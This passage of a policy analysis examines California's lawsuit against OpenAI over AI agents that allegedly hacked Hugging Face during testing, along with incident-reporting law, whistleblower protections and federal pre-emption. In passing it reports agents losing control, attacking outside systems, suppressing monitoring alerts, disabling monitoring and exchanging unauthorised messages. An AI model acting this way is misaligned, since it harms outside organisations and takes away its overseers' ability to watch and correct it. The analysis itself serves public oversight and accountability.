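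The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the risks of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online outweigh its benefits to society.

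California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of that penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted each of 100,000 customers who had relied on a misleading promise, the total would be $250 million. In either case, the court order would probably matter more than the money.

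OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and to its stronger safeguards. He also said that OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees and cites the breach of the Australian health portal.

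The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions testimony to Congress from METR and others that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches. But similar failures at competitors don't excuse a company's own. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

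Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial. The number is also tiny compared with the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, although one incident involved about 700 agents. Nobody can compare OpenAI's count with another company's without knowing how OpenAI defined a loss of control.

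California's reporting law may not have required a report on any of them, because a loss of control is reportable only if it injures or kills someone. The state apparently learned the number through an investigation that began after the attack had become widely known.

The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. The state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, and OpenAI's own technical report describes several warnings that staff did not fully follow up. For the nuisance claim, the known attacks directly affected a fairly small number of organisations, so the state has to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is serious enough to count as a nuisance and that it continues despite OpenAI's new safeguards. The court has not ruled on anything yet.

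### What general law can and can't do

California's officials said that SB 53 didn't require a report of the attack, but the state sued over it three months later. A company can therefore be sued over an incident that falls outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

General law also offers stronger remedies. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. SB 53 does not require developers to monitor test models, so such an order would place roughly that duty on OpenAI alone. Ho also expects that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first.

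Regulating through lawsuits is slow and unpredictable, however. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't specify how many people should be watching a hacking test on a Sunday. If OpenAI loses, other developers will have to guess how much of the order would apply to them, and if it wins, they may conclude that they need to do very little. A judge is also less well placed than a specialist agency to decide how a test environment should work.

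Other authorities are also using general law. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA (2026)). Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the whole industry, according to Myrow.

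A federal law also prohibits hacking, but it mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. Prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults. Florida, which describes its case as the first by any state against the company, also relies on public nuisance and consumer-protection law and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)).

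### Do lawsuits discourage honest reports?

A lawyer at another AI company could conclude from the California case that it is safer not to look for loss of control over AI agents, because a company that never looks has nothing to disclose. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and the number was soon in headlines around the world. Mint reports that OpenAI had promised on 16 September to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". In early October it disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites that disclosure in the lawsuit, according to the Associated Press.

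But the state is also suing over what it calls a lack of candour, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the company would have been better off saying more. In July, OpenAI couldn't really have concealed the attack, because Hugging Face had found and announced it before OpenAI knew about it.

The discouraging effect is probably real, and strongest for incidents that no outsider would discover, which are the ones officials most need to hear about. New York's law makes the effect worse because DIGIT must consider sending each report to the Attorney General and the Act does not bar her from using it in court.

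Legislators could keep incident reports out of evidence while still letting authorities penalize the conduct they describe. CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, keeps a company's incident report out of evidence but doesn't shield records the company made for other reasons. A similar rule for AI would let the Attorney General sue over the hospital case using logs and witnesses, but not the developer's filing of 4 March. A company should lose this protection if it reports late or dishonestly, including by leaving out the worst fact. Experience in aviation shows that people report more freely under rules of this kind.

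The authorities would lose little evidence as a result. A "short and plain statement" written within three days is rarely the best evidence available, and its main value is in helping officials decide what to investigate.

### Insiders who speak up

Employees may be the only people outside a company's management who know that it has missed a report. California protects employees of frontier developers who raise concerns, and a court can award attorney's fees to those who successfully sue over retaliation. Large developers must also run an internal reporting channel. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, employees can use it to report information that they believe in good faith shows either a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

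These protections have two serious weaknesses. One is that legislators removed contractors from them, as the Assembly's analysis confirms. Developers often hire outsiders to test their models, and a contractor who finds a falsified log may have more to lose than an employee, since the company can decline to renew the contract. New York has no whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI, but its general labour law protects many independent contractors as well as employees, so a contractor who reports a concern may be better protected there.

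The other weakness is the high threshold. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents exchanging messages without permission in May 2026 could hardly have known that this pointed to a danger of more than 50 deaths, and she might have found no breach of the law to report. A fairer test would be whether the employee reasonably believed that a model had escaped or deceived its developer's controls, which she could judge from what she had seen.

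Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The complaint already quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A confidential report with dates and log entries would be more useful to an investigator than public statements like that.

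### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress could end most of this by overriding, or pre-empting, state AI laws, but so far it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed another attempt at pre-emption that November. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state's law by executive order. California's law remains in force, and New York and Illinois are preparing to apply theirs in January.

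The case for a single national rule is fairly strong. A frontier model is the same in New York as in California, and reporting one incident on three forms doesn't make the model safer. New York's legislators are also, in effect, setting rules for companies and users in other states, where voters didn't elect them.

California accepts this reasoning within its own borders. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't set its own for the companies based there. But California replaced local rules with a statewide one. A federal law that cancelled the state duties without creating an equivalent would leave officials to rely on voluntary disclosure and on victims who notice that something is wrong.

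It would also stop the states from producing evidence that Congress needs. Ziosi and her co-authors write that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to collect information in the meantime, and suggest that California's experience could inform federal policy. That argument would be more persuasive if the state's reporting threshold had covered more of the incidents of 2026, though mandatory reporting under SB 53 is still better than none.

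If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, developers would no longer have to report to DIGIT or Cal OES, but California could probably continue its case against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance apply to every business. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development in any form, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably ask the court in San Francisco to dismiss the case.
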